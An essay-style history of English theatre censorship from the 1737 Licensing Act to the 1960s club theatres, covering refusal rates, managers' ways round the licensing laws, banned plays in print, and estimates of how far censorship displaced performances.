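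Negotiations with the Lord Chamberlain's office could be slow, and the Royal Court Theatre spent six months exchanging letters over one of Samuel Beckett's plays. When the company submitted John Osborne's *A Patriot for Me* in August 1964, the office asked for changes, particularly to two scenes. Osborne refused, and the company performed the play unlicensed for the members of a society. The Lord Chamberlain, Lord Cobbold, told the House of Lords in 1966 that it was "a little misleading" to call the play banned. Lord Goodman replied that the changes would have removed at least one complete scene. Applicants still had no right of appeal, and UK Parliament's record of the debate shows that Cobbold agreed with critics of that arrangement.

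### How many plays officials refused

Adam Matthew Digital's *Censoring the Stage* puts refusals between 1737 and 1800 at around 3% of the plays submitted. The 1909 committee found that the Lord Chamberlain's office had refused about 30 of some 7,000 plays, over a period that Lord Newton, a committee member, gave as ten years. In March 1912 he added that the office had passed about 1,800 more and rejected 12 since the committee's report. The most often quoted figures for later years cover 1922 to 1938, when Lord Cromer was Lord Chamberlain.

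| Period | Plays | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737–1800 | Not stated | Not stated | About 3% |
| About ten years before 1909 | About 7,000 | About 30 | 0.4% |
| Late 1909 to March 1912 | About 1,800 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 1922–1938 | Nearly 13,000 licensed | Under 200 | At most 1.5% |

The Cromer figures roughly match the yearly averages usually quoted beside them, 820 licences and 12 refusals, which would give 13,120 licences and 192 refusals over 16 years. For the 1960s, Lord Annan gave only a count of refusals, two or three plays a year. He was counting plays refused "in the form in which the author wrote them", and some of these may later have received a licence in another form.

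The eighteenth-century refusal rate is the least certain. Eighteenth Century Drama's *What the Larpent Collection Contains* estimates that the office should have received about 3,874 English plays and related pieces up to 1824, but only roughly 1,990 manuscripts survive. The missing scripts include *The School for Scandal*, which the office must have licensed. If the 3% covers only surviving scripts, and officials licensed all the lost ones, the true refusal rate would be about 1.5%. If refused scripts were more likely to disappear, the rate would be higher than 3%.

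The share of plays refused was more than three times as high under Cromer as before 1909, but the table doesn't show that the censors became stricter, because playwrights may have been sending in bolder plays. The 1909 committee had explained the earlier growth in complaints in a similar way, attributing it to more serious writers turning to the stage rather than to stricter censorship.

### What the refusals leave out

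The refusal count leaves out plays that the office changed. The Examiner told the 1909 committee that he had plays altered almost every week. If that means about 50 a year out of 700, the office was changing around 7% of plays while refusing 0.4%. Newton's later figures include only 14 plays licensed subject to alteration in more than two years, far fewer than almost weekly changes would produce. He may have counted only licences with a written condition and left out plays whose authors agreed to changes beforehand.

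Plays that authors softened before the Examiner saw them are missing too. Dramatists who could predict his objections had good reason to avoid them, as did managers choosing which scripts to buy. Kinservik's *Disciplining Satire* (2002) describes the Act as training playwrights to write acceptable satire. This would explain why most outright bans seem to date from the early years and why so few plays were refused later, once writers and managers had learned the Examiner's preferences.

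Newton did not accept that the censorship had harmed the theatre much. When he and his colleagues asked witnesses to name people it had deterred from writing plays, he could remember only one eminent name, and that man had a play running in 1912. He concluded that most people who wrote no plays were unable to write them. Lord Lytton replied with the story of a child who said that pins had saved many lives "by people not swallowing" them. He meant that nobody can count the plays that authors never wrote. But a witness had read out to the committee letters from well-known writers who gave the censorship as one of their reasons for avoiding the stage.

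Those letters came from people with a cause to support, and "one of their reasons" could be a minor one. J. M. Barrie is a better witness because he admitted that he had never had any trouble with the censor, so he had no refusal of his own to resent. UK Parliament's *Joint Select Committee on Stage Plays (Censorship)* records that he still told the committee that censorship "makes our drama a more puerile thing". The committee agreed that the number of refusals did not measure the effect of censorship. It said that a censor of newspapers might touch fewer than one article in a thousand and still have an immense effect.

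A play that an author abandons because of the censor belongs in L, the fall in licensed activity used to calculate the displacement ratio r, but no register lists it. Suppose the office refuses ten plays and unlicensed theatres stage five of them. If we count only the refusals, r = 5/10 = 0.5. If authors also abandoned ten other plays, r = 5/20 = 0.25. An estimate based on refused plays will therefore overstate displacement, unless unlicensed theatres also staged plays that nobody had submitted.

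### The first seasons

The immediate effects were easier to see. Fielding ended his season at the Haymarket before staging some pieces he had already announced, and the Act silenced Giffard's company. *Season of 1737-1738* records relatively few new plays and far fewer performances the following season. Queen Caroline's death that November also contributed, since all the theatres stayed closed until the new year.

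New plays also met a hostile audience. The first two works performed under the new system were *The Nest of Plays* and a farce called *The Coffee House*, and a newspaper reported on 28 January 1738 that both were "damn'd by the Town". The printed edition of *The Nest of Plays* contains a complaint about people determined to silence the first fruits of the Act, according to the London Stage Database. Some theatregoers were punishing plays for having a licence, so a manager considering a new comedy now had to worry about the audience as well as the Lord Chamberlain. Only 18 manuscripts survive in the Examiner's collection for 1737 to 1739, but about half of the whole collection is missing, so this is weak evidence of how many plays managers sent in.

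In 1739 the officials used their power to forbid Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa*, in which a Swedish hero frees his country from Danish tyranny. The Irish Times' *Self-defeating censorship from 18th century theatre to Father Ted* (2023) calls it the first play refused under the Act, and treats it as proof that Chesterfield was right that refusals help sell books.

After the Act, both patent theatres, especially Covent Garden, revived Shakespeare plays that companies had neglected for years. The theatres did not have to submit these plays for licensing. But a group of women known as Shakespeare's Ladies had also been pressing for the revivals, so the Act was not the only cause.

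At the London fairs, where booths had long put on short plays, fewer showmen than usual advertised in the newspapers. Some may have stayed away, and others may have carried on quietly. The actress Charlotte Charke, Colley Cibber's daughter, took over an old tennis court and advertised a long series of puppet performances there in the style of the regular playhouses.

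## How managers and authors got round the Act before 1843

For three years after the Licensing Act took effect, Londoners could see plays only at Drury Lane and Covent Garden. Then Henry Giffard, whose company the Act had shut down, reopened his old theatre in Goodman's Fields. The fines for acting applied only to performances "for hire, gain, or reward", so he stopped charging for plays.

### A concert with a free play

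Giffard charged for a concert and put on a play free in the interval. His notice for 14 September 1741, recorded in the London Stage Database, advertises vocal and instrumental music in two parts, at three shillings, two shillings or one, with a comedy in between "gratis by Persons for their Diversion". This wording let Giffard claim that he gained nothing from the comedy, since spectators paid nothing for it, and that nobody had hired the actors, since they were amusing themselves. The notice also called the building "the late Theatre", implying that it was no longer one. Giffard led the comedy's cast of thirteen and used the same formula all season.

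He had already completed one full season this way. Eighteenth Century Drama's *Season of 1740-1741* calls his reopening the first major relaxation of the Act's restraints. His trouble began with the success of David Garrick, who became the most celebrated English actor of the century. Garrick played Richard III on 19 October 1741 as an unnamed gentleman. According to a newspaper report in the London Stage Database's entry for that date, his reception was the most extraordinary ever known "upon such an Occasion". Soon "coaches and chariots with coronets" surrounded the remote playhouse, according to a line from 1761 quoted in L-P Archaeology's *Goodmans Fields Theatre*.

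Eighteenth Century Drama's *Season of 1741-1742* counts 189 performances at Drury Lane, 172 at Covent Garden and 174 at Goodman's Fields. Goodman's Fields, which had no right to stage plays, therefore gave about a third of the performances at the three playhouses. Giffard's company there would probably have played about as often without the Act. If so, the displacement ratio for this one company, counted in performances, was close to 1 that season. It had been 0 for the first three seasons after the Act, and it soon fell to 0 again. Moody writes in *Illegitimate Theatre in London* that the owners of the patent theatres were furious about Garrick and that Giffard was threatened with prosecution. Giffard closed in 1742 with a performance of *The Beggar's Opera*, and by 1747 Garrick was managing Drury Lane.

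Other managers kept using the concert formula. In 1744 Theophilus Cibber, Colley's son, put on *Romeo and Juliet* at the Haymarket until the patent theatres got the magistrate Sir Thomas de Veil to enforce the Act. Yet in the same season, according to Eighteenth Century Drama, the minor theatres gave some 200 performances, at least 100 of them at the New Wells in Goodman's Fields. The New Wells had a company of more than fifty actors and dancers. A formal complaint in May 1744 had sought to have a court close it, along with Sadler's Wells and two similar places, but the London Stage Database records that all four advertised the same entertainments as before.

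The Act took a long time to reduce the number of performances. *The London Stage* says that the expansion of London theatre halted completely in 1747, but one of the New Wells houses was still advertising a concert with *The London Merchant*, a tragedy of 1731, in December 1748. The calendar's introduction to the 1750–51 season says that the Act was "beginning to take effect" on the total number of performances, thirteen years after Parliament passed it.

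### A dish of chocolate

Samuel Foote, an actor and mimic, opened *The Diversions of the Morning* at the Haymarket on 22 April 1747. At first he too gave it free after a concert. Within days he tried another way round the Act. He invited his friends to "drink a Dish of Chocolate with him" at noon and promised that Sir Dilberry Diddle would be there, according to the London Stage Database's entry for 25 April 1747. The day before, he had advertised tickets at a coffee house near Temple Bar.

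Foote relied on the same words in the Act as Giffard, but sold refreshments instead of music. The Act's clause against free plays in taverns covered only places that sold liquor. It apparently didn't cover chocolate, or at least no official successfully argued that it did. By starting at noon, Foote also avoided competing with the patent theatres for an evening audience. But by June he was confident enough to move to half past six and offer tea instead, and in November he was advertising "The 37th Day".

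Giffard had mostly staged old plays, but Foote's show was new. The University of Toronto's *The Diversions of the Morning, by Samuel Foote* describes its main attraction as imitations of well-known actors, including Garrick, James Quin and Peg Woffington. The Examiner could have learned little about these from a script, and none of the show appeared in print until 1795. Foote therefore avoided the reading of scripts as well as the theatre monopoly, although he was making fun of actors and not of ministers.

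Foote eventually obtained a patent of his own, after losing a leg in a riding accident that the Duke of York witnessed. It allowed him to perform plays at the Haymarket in the summer, when the two large theatres were closed. He then began to evade its terms. In the winter of 1773, when he could not lawfully stage a comedy with actors, he used puppets to perform one called *The Handsome Housemaid*. In the last scene, constables arrest Foote and the puppets for vagrancy, and a court releases them because it cannot decide whether he is a man or a puppet. Members of Parliament reportedly left a debate to see the show. The audience in the gallery, disappointed that it had no fight, broke up the orchestra.

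### Licences for music and dancing

Parliament returned to the subject in 1751 because it was worried about theft. The *Disorderly Houses Act 1751* (Irish Statute Book) attributes robberies partly to places where "the lower sort of people" spent their money on pleasure. From December 1752, anyone who kept a place for public music, dancing or similar entertainment in London, Westminster or the surrounding twenty miles needed an annual licence from the magistrates. The penalty for opening without one was £100, payable to whoever sued. Licensed places could not open before 5 p.m. The patent theatres were exempt.

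The 1751 Act made both earlier devices riskier. A manager now needed a licence for a concert to use it as lawful cover for a play, and a noon entertainment like Foote's would have broken the rule on hours. But the Act also gave minor theatres a lawful business for the first time. A theatre such as Sadler's Wells could employ a permanent company for singing, dancing and acrobatics, and then see how much acting it could add.

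Moody points out that the magistrates' licences for these houses made no provision for checking texts, because Parliament was worried about idleness and crime and assumed these shows had no text to check. This left a large part of London entertainment outside the Lord Chamberlain's control, including Sadler's Wells to the north, and Astley's Amphitheatre and the Royal Circus south of the Thames.

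The Olympic and the Sans Pareil (later called the Adelphi), both minor theatres within Westminster, held annual licences from the Lord Chamberlain, and their managers had to send him scripts. *Romantic and Revolutionary theatre, 1789–1860* (Roy, Emeljanow and colleagues, 2003) reprints an 1826 circular from George Colman the younger, who had become Examiner in 1824. He told managers that even a song already performed or printed elsewhere counted as new when it reached their theatres. A comic song could therefore be free of censorship at the Surrey, as the Royal Circus was by then called, but need a licence across the river at the Adelphi.

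### The Royalty Theatre

John Palmer, a comic actor, made the first open challenge to the monopoly. In 1787 he announced that his new Royalty Theatre, near the Tower of London, would open with *As You Like It*, followed by a farce by Garrick. He argued that the usual restrictions did not apply because the area around the Tower had its own legal status. The patent owners replied by publishing extracts from the vagrancy laws. Palmer then gave the first night's performance as a benefit for the London Hospital, so he could say it was not for gain.

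He performed Shakespeare for one night. The patent owners started proceedings against him and his company, and a magistrate sent several of the actors to prison. Magistrates from Tower Hamlets released them on bail, but the Court of King's Bench overturned that decision. When the theatre reopened two weeks later, it avoided tragedy and comedy.

The patent owners now claimed that their monopoly covered speech on stage. They prosecuted the clown Carlo Delpini for saying the words "roast beef" in a performance without music. No statute mentioned speech in those terms, but minor theatres came to treat the claim as a rule, mainly because their managers feared the cost of prosecution.

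Palmer's defeat made other managers worry about their own position. Sadler's Wells, Astley's and the Royal Circus asked Parliament in 1788 to protect their entertainments, but Richard Brinsley Sheridan, an MP and the manager of Drury Lane, obstructed the bill. Parliament did pass another Act that year, which let justices of the peace license plays occasionally outside the London area. This gave provincial actors, whom no official had previously been able to license, a lawful way to work, but the monopoly in London remained.

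### Plays set to music

Minor theatres could not perform spoken prose, so they used rhyming couplets and recitative, which is speech half sung to music. Actors also held up linen scrolls with dialogue written on them for the audience to read. A writer in 1813, whose article Roy and colleagues reprint, had seen plays in which somebody struck a harpsichord after every few sentences. Visitors thought this was an accident, but its purpose was to let the manager call the play a melodrama, which then meant a drama with music.

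Some Westminster theatres got round the Act by calling their plays burlettas. The Lord Chamberlain's licence for the Sans Pareil in 1817 allowed "Burlettas, Music and Dancing with Spectacles and Pantomime" from Michaelmas to Easter, but did not define a burletta. In 1818 the patent theatres told the Lord Chamberlain that a burletta was a piece in verse accompanied by music, and complained that the Olympic and the Sans Pareil were staging ordinary plays under that name. One of these plays was *Fazio*, a tragedy by Henry Milman.

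In their complaint, the patent owners said that these theatres took more than £130 a night on average, and that all or most of it came "from the doors of the two Patent Theatres". They had good reason to exaggerate, and they could not have known where each spectator would otherwise have gone. According to a document of 1832 in the Covent Garden letterbook, London had a million and a quarter people, and many of the best-educated lived about two hours' journey from either patent house. Some of the people at the Olympic would surely have stayed at home if it had closed. The £130 is therefore better evidence of how much business the burletta houses did than of how much the patent theatres lost.

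Robert William Elliston went furthest with this method. In 1809, after buying the Royal Circus, he staged *Macbeth* as a burletta, with the dialogue cut and rewritten for music and mime. Tames (2016) argues in *Playing Monopoly* that this was the first major invasion of the patent theatres' repertoire. She describes Elliston's campaign as largely self-interested and notes that he turned to evasion only after his formal challenges had failed. In her view, London had a free stage in practice from at least 1826.

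In 1832 the critic John Payne Collier told a parliamentary committee that the minor theatres had no good actors, because they "are always acting under the apprehension of a prosecution". He favoured abolishing the monopoly and may have exaggerated. But according to Moody, the patent owners nearly always chose to prosecute productions with a well-known performer, which gives Collier's claim some support. A minor theatre could usually stage a play without being prosecuted if its actors were little known. The productions that would have drawn the most spectators away from Drury Lane were also the most likely to be prosecuted, and this kept displacement smaller when measured by audiences than by performances.

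### Penny theatres

The poorest theatres did not rely on the wording of the law. In the 1830s, speculators opened stages in warehouses, yards and workshops, charged a penny, and put on shortened melodramas with comic songs. A report in *The Times*, reprinted by Roy and colleagues, describes a police raid in March 1838 on one of these theatres in Mortimer Market, off Tottenham Court Road. The owner had let the premises in January to a man who said he wanted to make chairs.

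The police arrested twelve people, including the manager, Edward Ewyn, who was taking money at the door. The programme was two plays, *The Spectre of the Grave* and *The Key of the Little Door*, with a comic song from Ewyn between them. Neighbours had complained about gunfire, sword fights and shrieking, and the magistrate thought poor children were stealing to pay for admission. Nobody at the hearing objected to anything in the plays.

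An inspector had warned Ewyn a month earlier, and Ewyn had told him that magistrates had no power in the matter. The magistrate released everyone but ordered them to remove the seats and scenery that day and threatened to arrest them if they performed again. Another raid followed in Lambeth in January 1839. Since a theatre of this kind could fit into a rented workshop, closing one probably did little to prevent another from opening.

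### Were managers avoiding the monopoly or the censor?

Most of these performances are evidence about the monopoly. *Richard III*, *As You Like It* and *Macbeth* were old plays, and a patent theatre could have staged any of them without sending in a script. Covent Garden had itself performed *Fazio* in February 1818, a few months before the patent owners complained about it. The Surrey had staged it two years earlier under another title, so the play had moved from an uncensored theatre to a censored one. Officials and the patent owners were arguing about which theatres could stage these plays, and officials had no objection to their content.

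Grub Street Project's *Pamela. A comedy* records that Goodman's Fields gave a new play its first run from 9 to 21 November 1741. The play, probably by Giffard, was adapted from Samuel Richardson's novel about a maidservant who resists her employer. If Giffard's performances really were free, he had to neither submit a new script nor pay the fine for acting. But nothing suggests that the Examiner would have refused this play, so it hardly shows that censorship was driving plays to Goodman's Fields.

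The best evidence that licensing sometimes drove subjects elsewhere comes from 1789. Covent Garden prepared a play about the fall of the Bastille, but the Examiner banned it. The Royal Circus did not need his approval to stage John Dent's *The Bastille* that October, and the play ran for more than seventy nights with Palmer as the hero. Astley's staged *Paris in an Uproar*. London audiences could therefore see the French Revolution acted out, but only at theatres known for horse shows.

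Dent's piece may have had as many performances as the refused play would have had at a patent theatre, or more, because few new plays there ran for seventy nights. But Dent's was a different work, so the refused script itself did not move to the Royal Circus. His treatment of the revolution was also very loyal to the Crown. At the end Britannia descended with portraits of George III and Queen Charlotte, and told the French to build their future on Britain's plan. A magistrate did send Palmer to gaol during the run, but on a charge of speaking prose. The Examiner might have banned even this version from Covent Garden. Nobody can tell how he would have treated a more radical one, or whether the Royal Circus would have dared to stage it.

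Political plays also appeared at the censored theatres. In 1784 the elder George Colman, who had succeeded Foote at the Haymarket, submitted *The Election of the Managers*, which turned the candidates in a recent Westminster election into rival theatre managers. Moody describes it as full of allusions to the American war, although Poser says that the 1737 Act effectively banned plays about the great political questions, particularly that war. The Examiner, John Larpent, struck out a few phrases about consuls and a "literary Republick" but left repeated references to political corruption. An author therefore had some room to write about politics with a licence, and did not always need Sadler's Wells.

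No one knows how many minor theatre pieces would have failed the Examiner's reading. Most theatres outside Westminster sent him nothing. Eighteenth Century Drama reports that the surviving collection of scripts does not represent all the theatres, which puzzled the theatre historian Allardyce Nicoll. Later owners lost some of the manuscripts. The rest of the gap is what one would expect if managers staged plays under names that did not require them to submit a script.

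### The committee of 1832 and the Act of 1843

By 1832 about twenty theatres were open in greater London. The MP and novelist Edward Bulwer persuaded the Commons to set up a select committee on the theatre, which he chaired. The manager of the Haymarket told the committee that his cheaper seats were "most excessively affected" by minor theatres playing the regular drama. William Charles Macready, a leading tragic actor, expected abolishing the monopoly on regular drama to help actors, who could earn more from short engagements at small theatres. But he thought the public would lose, because no theatre could then keep a strong company together.

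The committee reported in August 1832 that the monopoly had neither preserved the dignity of the drama nor done the patent theatres much financial good. It also admitted that "the Legitimate Drama" was hard to define in law. Managers had exploited that difficulty for decades by adding harpsichord music and calling their plays burlettas. The committee proposed letting every existing theatre perform any play that the censor had approved. It also proposed that the Lord Chamberlain should have to license a new theatre if most of the householders in a large parish or district asked for one.

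The committee's plan would have extended the censorship. In 1835 the Examiner collected £291 18s in reading fees from the theatres under the Lord Chamberlain, which at two guineas each comes to 139 fees. He would have had far more to read if all the minor theatres had to send him their plays. The committee noted this and suggested that he might lower his fees without losing income.

The Commons passed Bulwer's bill, but the Lords defeated it in August 1833, and the monopoly lasted another ten years. His proposals for playwrights had more success, and an Act of 1833 gave authors control over performances of their plays.

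When Parliament replaced the 1737 Act in August 1843, it dealt with the old evasions one at a time. Actors now counted as acting for hire if anyone took money "directly or indirectly", or if spectators had to buy any article to get in. This covered Giffard's charge for a concert and Foote's for chocolate. The definition of a stage play expressly included burlettas, melodramas and pantomimes, so a manager could not avoid the law by calling a tragedy one of these. If the authorities proved that a theatre was showing plays to the public, its keeper had to prove that he had a licence.

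These rules would have closed most of the minor theatres if Parliament had kept the monopoly. Instead, Parliament let them apply for licences, and people facing prosecution under the old Act could have the case dropped by paying the costs so far. The Surrey applied that year. Theatres south of the river could now perform *Macbeth* without harpsichord accompaniment. In return, managers throughout Great Britain had to submit every new play they meant to stage for hire, so theatres south of the river had to send their new melodramas to the Examiner for the first time.

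The penalties also suggest that by 1843 Parliament cared more about controlling plays than controlling theatres. In 1737 an actor owed £50 for performing in an unauthorised place and the same for performing an unapproved new play. After 1843 the maximum for performing in an unlicensed theatre was £10 a day, while the maximum for performing an unapproved play was still £50, and the theatre also lost its licence.

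To get one of the new licences, a manager had to promise up to £500 as security for good behaviour and find two other people to promise up to £100 each. An established theatre like the Surrey could do this without much difficulty. It was probably impossible for a man with a penny theatre in a chair-maker's workshop, so the poorest performers remained outside the law after 1843.

### Banned plays in print

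Authors could lawfully publish plays that the Lord Chamberlain had refused, unless the text was seditious, blasphemous or otherwise criminal. English printers had needed no licence since 1695, when Parliament let the last press licensing law lapse.

John Gay was the first to show how much money an author could make by publishing a banned play. His *Beggar's Opera* was the great success of 1728, and its thieves and highwaymen reminded audiences of Walpole's government. Later that year the Lord Chamberlain used powers that predated the Act to ban the sequel, *Polly*, before it opened. Gay published it in 1729 by subscription, meaning that supporters promised in advance to buy copies. The Duchess of Queensberry collected so many subscriptions at court that the king told her to stay away. Samuel Johnson wrote in his life of Gay that the first play had earned £400 and that the profit of the second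 was "near thrice as much", or close to £1,200.

Henry Brooke did the same in 1739 with *Gustavus Vasa*, the first play refused under the new Act. The usual estimate of his profit is about £1,000. Neither figure is exact, since Brooke's is a round number from later accounts and Johnson was writing half a century after *Polly*.

Chesterfield predicted that refusals would sell books, and he was right about these two authors. If *Polly* would otherwise have earned Gay the same £400 as *The Beggar's Opera*, the displacement ratio measured by his income was about 3. Some estimates of his earnings from *The Beggar's Opera* are much higher, which would lower the ratio. Measured by performances, the ratio was 0, because no London theatre staged *Polly* until 1777.

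The profit from a subscription does not by itself show how many people read a play, because it also depends on how rich and how angry the author's friends were. Chesterfield had imagined people buying refused plays for sixpence. At that price Gay would have needed to sell 48,000 copies to take £1,200, before paying the printer. Much more likely, fewer buyers paid well above sixpence, many of them to annoy Walpole.

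Gay and Brooke were also unusual. Gay was already famous and had a duchess selling copies for him, and the opposition to Walpole had taken up both men's cause. A lesser-known playwright could also print a farce that the Examiner had refused, but he had no such help selling it. The high profits on *Polly* and *Gustavus Vasa* are therefore a poor guide to how much money most authors lost when a play was refused.

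### Fielding and the novel

In the preface to his *Plays Unpleasant* (1898), George Bernard Shaw wrote that Walpole's censorship drove Fielding from plays to novels, out of "the trade of Molière and Aristophanes" and into that of Cervantes. Since then, Shaw thought, the English novel had been a glory and the English drama a disgrace. Shaw had a grievance against the censor, who had refused to license *Mrs Warren's Profession*, one of the plays in the volume.

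He was right that the Act ended Fielding's career in the theatre as Fielding had known it. After June 1737 Fielding no longer had his company at the Haymarket or the freedom to mock ministers. He did write a little more for the stage, contrary to the usual account. His *Miss Lucy in Town* was the only new play at Drury Lane in the 1741–42 season. It was a sequel to *The Virgin Unmasked*, an older farce of his that Giffard had put on after *Richard III* on the night of Garrick's debut. Drury Lane staged another of Fielding's comedies in 1743.

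Fielding turned to law and journalism before he published fiction. He began training as a barrister in November 1737 and qualified in 1740. From 1739 he edited an opposition newspaper, *The Champion*, so his political satire, the part of his work that the Act had made hardest to stage, moved first into journalism. His first published fiction, *Shamela*, came out in 1741, nearly four years after the Act, and *Joseph Andrews* followed in February 1742.

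In between, in November 1740, Richardson published *Pamela*, which was enormously successful. *Shamela* is a parody of it, and *Joseph Andrews* begins as another, with Pamela's brother as the hero. Richardson was a printer who had never written for the theatre, and he got the idea for the book while compiling a volume of model letters. Walpole's censorship had nothing to do with his turning to fiction. Nor can it explain *Robinson Crusoe*, which Daniel Defoe published in 1719, before the Act. In *The Rise of the Novel* (1957), the critic Ian Watt gave more weight to the growth of a middle-class reading public, which would have existed without the Act.

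The Act may still have affected Fielding's decision to answer Richardson with a book. If he had been running a profitable theatre in 1741, he might have written a farce instead. The best evidence for this is that Giffard's version of *Pamela* opened at Goodman's Fields, in the interval of a concert, three months before *Joseph Andrews* appeared.

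## Private theatre clubs and the end of censorship

When Parliament replaced the Licensing Act in 1843, it closed the loopholes that Giffard and Foote had used. Under the new Act, actors counted as acting for hire if anyone took money, even indirectly. Before the end of the century, playgoers who wanted to see a play that the Lord Chamberlain had refused were getting round him by forming a society and putting the play on for its members.

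### Was a members' performance public?

The societies argued that a performance for members was private, like a play in somebody's drawing room, and that the Lord Chamberlain controlled only public ones. The Act of 1843 partly supported them. A manager needed a licence for a building used for the public performance of plays. But he had to submit any new script to be performed "for hire", and that rule did not mention the public. A society that rented a theatre for one evening might be outside the first rule, but the second very likely applied if the society charged its members anything, since a subscription is at least an indirect payment for the play.

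Eighty years after the first of these performances, lawyers still disagreed about whether theatre clubs came under the Lord Chamberlain's jurisdiction. In the Lords debate of 17 February 1966, reported in Hansard, Lord Annan said that people widely believed the clubs were exempt, but that some expert lawyers thought otherwise. In 1962 the Lord Chief Justice had cast further doubt on the clubs' position in a remark that was not part of his decision and so did not bind other courts. Annan suggested that the Lord Chamberlain might just be tolerating the clubs "as an act of grace". The Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, warned that a club's legal safety depended on its exact form, and that its managers could be prosecuted because they had not drafted their membership rules properly, whether or not the play was obscene.

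### Societies and club theatres

The first well-known case was Shelley's *The Cenci*, an 1819 tragedy about incest in a Roman family. In 1886 Shelley's admirers could not find a theatre that would take it. According to Feingold's *Of Censors and Correctors (Part II)* (2015), the Shelley Society then hired an Islington theatre and staged the play for its own members, including Robert Browning, Oscar Wilde and Bernard Shaw. The censor did not allow a public performance until 1922.

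In 1891 the critic J. T. Grein used the same method for Ibsen's *Ghosts*, in which a son inherits syphilis from his father. Grein's Independent Theatre performed it for subscribers. An Examiner of that period said that he had studied Ibsen's plays carefully and that "all the characters seem to me morally deranged". Feingold also credits the Independent Theatre with Shaw's *Mrs Warren's Profession* and Wilde's *Salome*, but other societies gave the first English performances of both. The Stage Society, founded in 1899, put on Shaw's play for its members in 1902, and the public could not see it until 1925. The MP Michael Foot overlooked those members when he told the Commons that nobody in Britain could see the play for 30 years (Hansard, 1966).

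Societies like these usually gave a play only one or two performances, on days when they could borrow a theatre and its actors. They provided only a small fraction of the performances and audience that a licensed run would have. They mattered more to authors and critics, who could see whether a play that had been refused a licence worked on stage.

The club theatres of the 1920s had their own premises and ran whole seasons. The Gate opened in 1925 on the top floor of a Covent Garden warehouse and moved two years later into a railway arch under Charing Cross Station. Some of the Gate's productions transferred to the West End before the theatre closed in 1940, according to the Theatres Trust's *Gate (i) & (ii)*. The Arts Theatre, a club with a proper playhouse near Leicester Square, opened in 1927.

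In 1938 an MP named Crowder asked the Home Secretary about what he said was a growing number of London theatres that avoided censorship "and other obligations of theatres" by charging a membership fee, often only a shilling. The Home Office minister replied that the Home Secretary had no reason to think there had been "any noteworthy increase", and that the department investigated any complaint (Hansard, 1938). He gave no figures, so perhaps nobody had counted the clubs. His reply does show that the government knew about them and did not regard their existence as a problem in itself.

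A play could be performed at a private club and also be licensed for a public theatre. In 1955 the Arts Theatre gave the first English performances of Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, showing its members the full text. The play moved later that year to the Criterion, a public theatre, with nearly all of the text intact. *Theatre Censorship – 6* (The Real Chrisparkle, 2018) records that the Criterion had to remove the word "erection" and change the name Fartov to Popov.

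Lord Auckland told the Lords about a similar case, a stage version of *Tom Jones* at Leatherhead, a club theatre in Surrey, in which a couple got into bed in full view. He said the Lord Chamberlain wanted a curtain round the bed when the play went to a public theatre in Colchester. The producer went to see the Lord Chamberlain and got the original scene back.

Clubs also staged plays that no censor had objected to. In 1951 the Watergate, a tiny club theatre off the Strand, put on *The Comedy of Errors*, which any public theatre could have performed without submitting a script to the censor. Counting all club performances would therefore greatly overstate how much theatre the censorship had pushed into clubs.

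### The New Watergate at the Comedy

The Lord Chamberlain demanded cuts to Arthur Miller's *A View from the Bridge*, in which a Brooklyn docker accuses a young man of being homosexual and kisses him to humiliate him. Miller refused to make them. In 1956 a group of managers turned the Comedy Theatre, an ordinary West End theatre, into the New Watergate Theatre Club, and the play opened there on 11 October, according to AusStage's *A View From the Bridge*.

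Two more American plays followed, both of which the Lord Chamberlain would not license because they referred to homosexuality. Robert Anderson's *Tea and Sympathy*, about a schoolboy whom others suspect of being gay, opened on 25 April 1957, and Tennessee Williams's *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* opened in 1958.

The people behind the club were theatre insiders. The programme transcribed in Madeleine's Stage's *Tea and Sympathy* lists Hugh Beaumont and Donald Albery among the directors of the company presenting the play. Beaumont ran the largest commercial producing firm in London. He and Albery could use the licensed system when it suited them, and they used a club for plays that could not get a licence.

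Accounts of the club's origins conflict. Dickson-Purdy (2008), in *1958*, says its founders set it up to defeat the censor a year before *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof*. That would be 1957, after *A View from the Bridge* had opened. But BroadwayWorld's *New Watergate Theatre* lists a show under that name in September 1953 and another in December 1955, so the club was at least three years old when it reached the Comedy. It had taken over the old Watergate, which faced demolition and was too small for the cast of Miller's play.

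Dickson-Purdy and Feingold both say that the club quickly attracted 13,000 members and had 64,000 by the time of *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof*. They may be relying on the same earlier account, so their agreement is not strong confirmation, but nothing in the record contradicts either number.

The Comedy had about 800 seats, compared with the old Watergate's 70 when it opened. If all 64,000 members had gone once, they would have filled the Comedy for 80 performances, or ten weeks at eight a week. At five shillings each, their membership fees would have come to £16,000. The club's ticket sales can't be worked out from its membership, since a member could see all three plays or none.

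The Comedy season is the clearest case of almost complete displacement in the history of the censorship. If *A View from the Bridge* had been licensed, Beaumont would probably have staged it in a theatre of about the same size, with much the same cast. Variety (1957) called the club production a hit. The displacement ratio for this play was therefore probably close to 1 measured by London performances, and may not have been much lower measured by audiences.

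The ratio was lower outside London. A licensed play could tour any theatre in the country, but an unlicensed one needed a club wherever it went. Britain's first major provincial club theatre, the New Shakespeare in Liverpool, opened on 31 October 1957, more than a year after the Comedy season began. According to Variety, it started with *A View from the Bridge* and planned to follow with *Tea and Sympathy*. Its third production was to be *Finian's Rainbow*, a musical that had already had a short West End run.

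In 1958 the Lord Chamberlain announced that he would no longer refuse a play merely because it had a homosexual character or theme. Dickson-Purdy attributes this change to the press campaign that followed *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof*. Lord Kennet thought that his committee, which was drafting a bill to end the censorship, had helped. Both could be right, because the bill and the crowds at the Comedy were putting pressure on the Lord Chamberlain's office in the same year.

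### What membership cost

The Comedy was an exception, and most authors whose plays went to a club lost money. Lord Annan's range of £200 to £2,000 applied to a typical refused play at a small club. John Osborne lost far more on *A Patriot for Me*, his play about a homosexual officer in the Austro-Hungarian army who is blackmailed by Russian agents.

The Royal Court Theatre staged it in 1965 for members of the English Stage Society, a club attached to the company that ran the theatre. It played to packed houses and won the *Evening Standard* award for the best play of the year. But the production was expensive, and the management lost £16,500 because the play could not move to a larger theatre for a longer run. Osborne bore half of the loss, £8,250, which is more than four times the top of Annan's range.

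Lord Goodman, the chairman of the Arts Council, doubted that abolishing the censorship would have saved Osborne's play. He did not think it was obscene, but he told the Lords that no lawyer could have promised a commercial manager that twelve ordinary jurors would agree, so no commercial theatre would have taken the risk. If he was right, Osborne's loss was partly due to the law of obscenity, and the Lord Chamberlain's refusal did less to keep the play out of commercial theatres than it appears. Goodman's argument is weaker for *A View from the Bridge*, which contained much less for a jury to object to.

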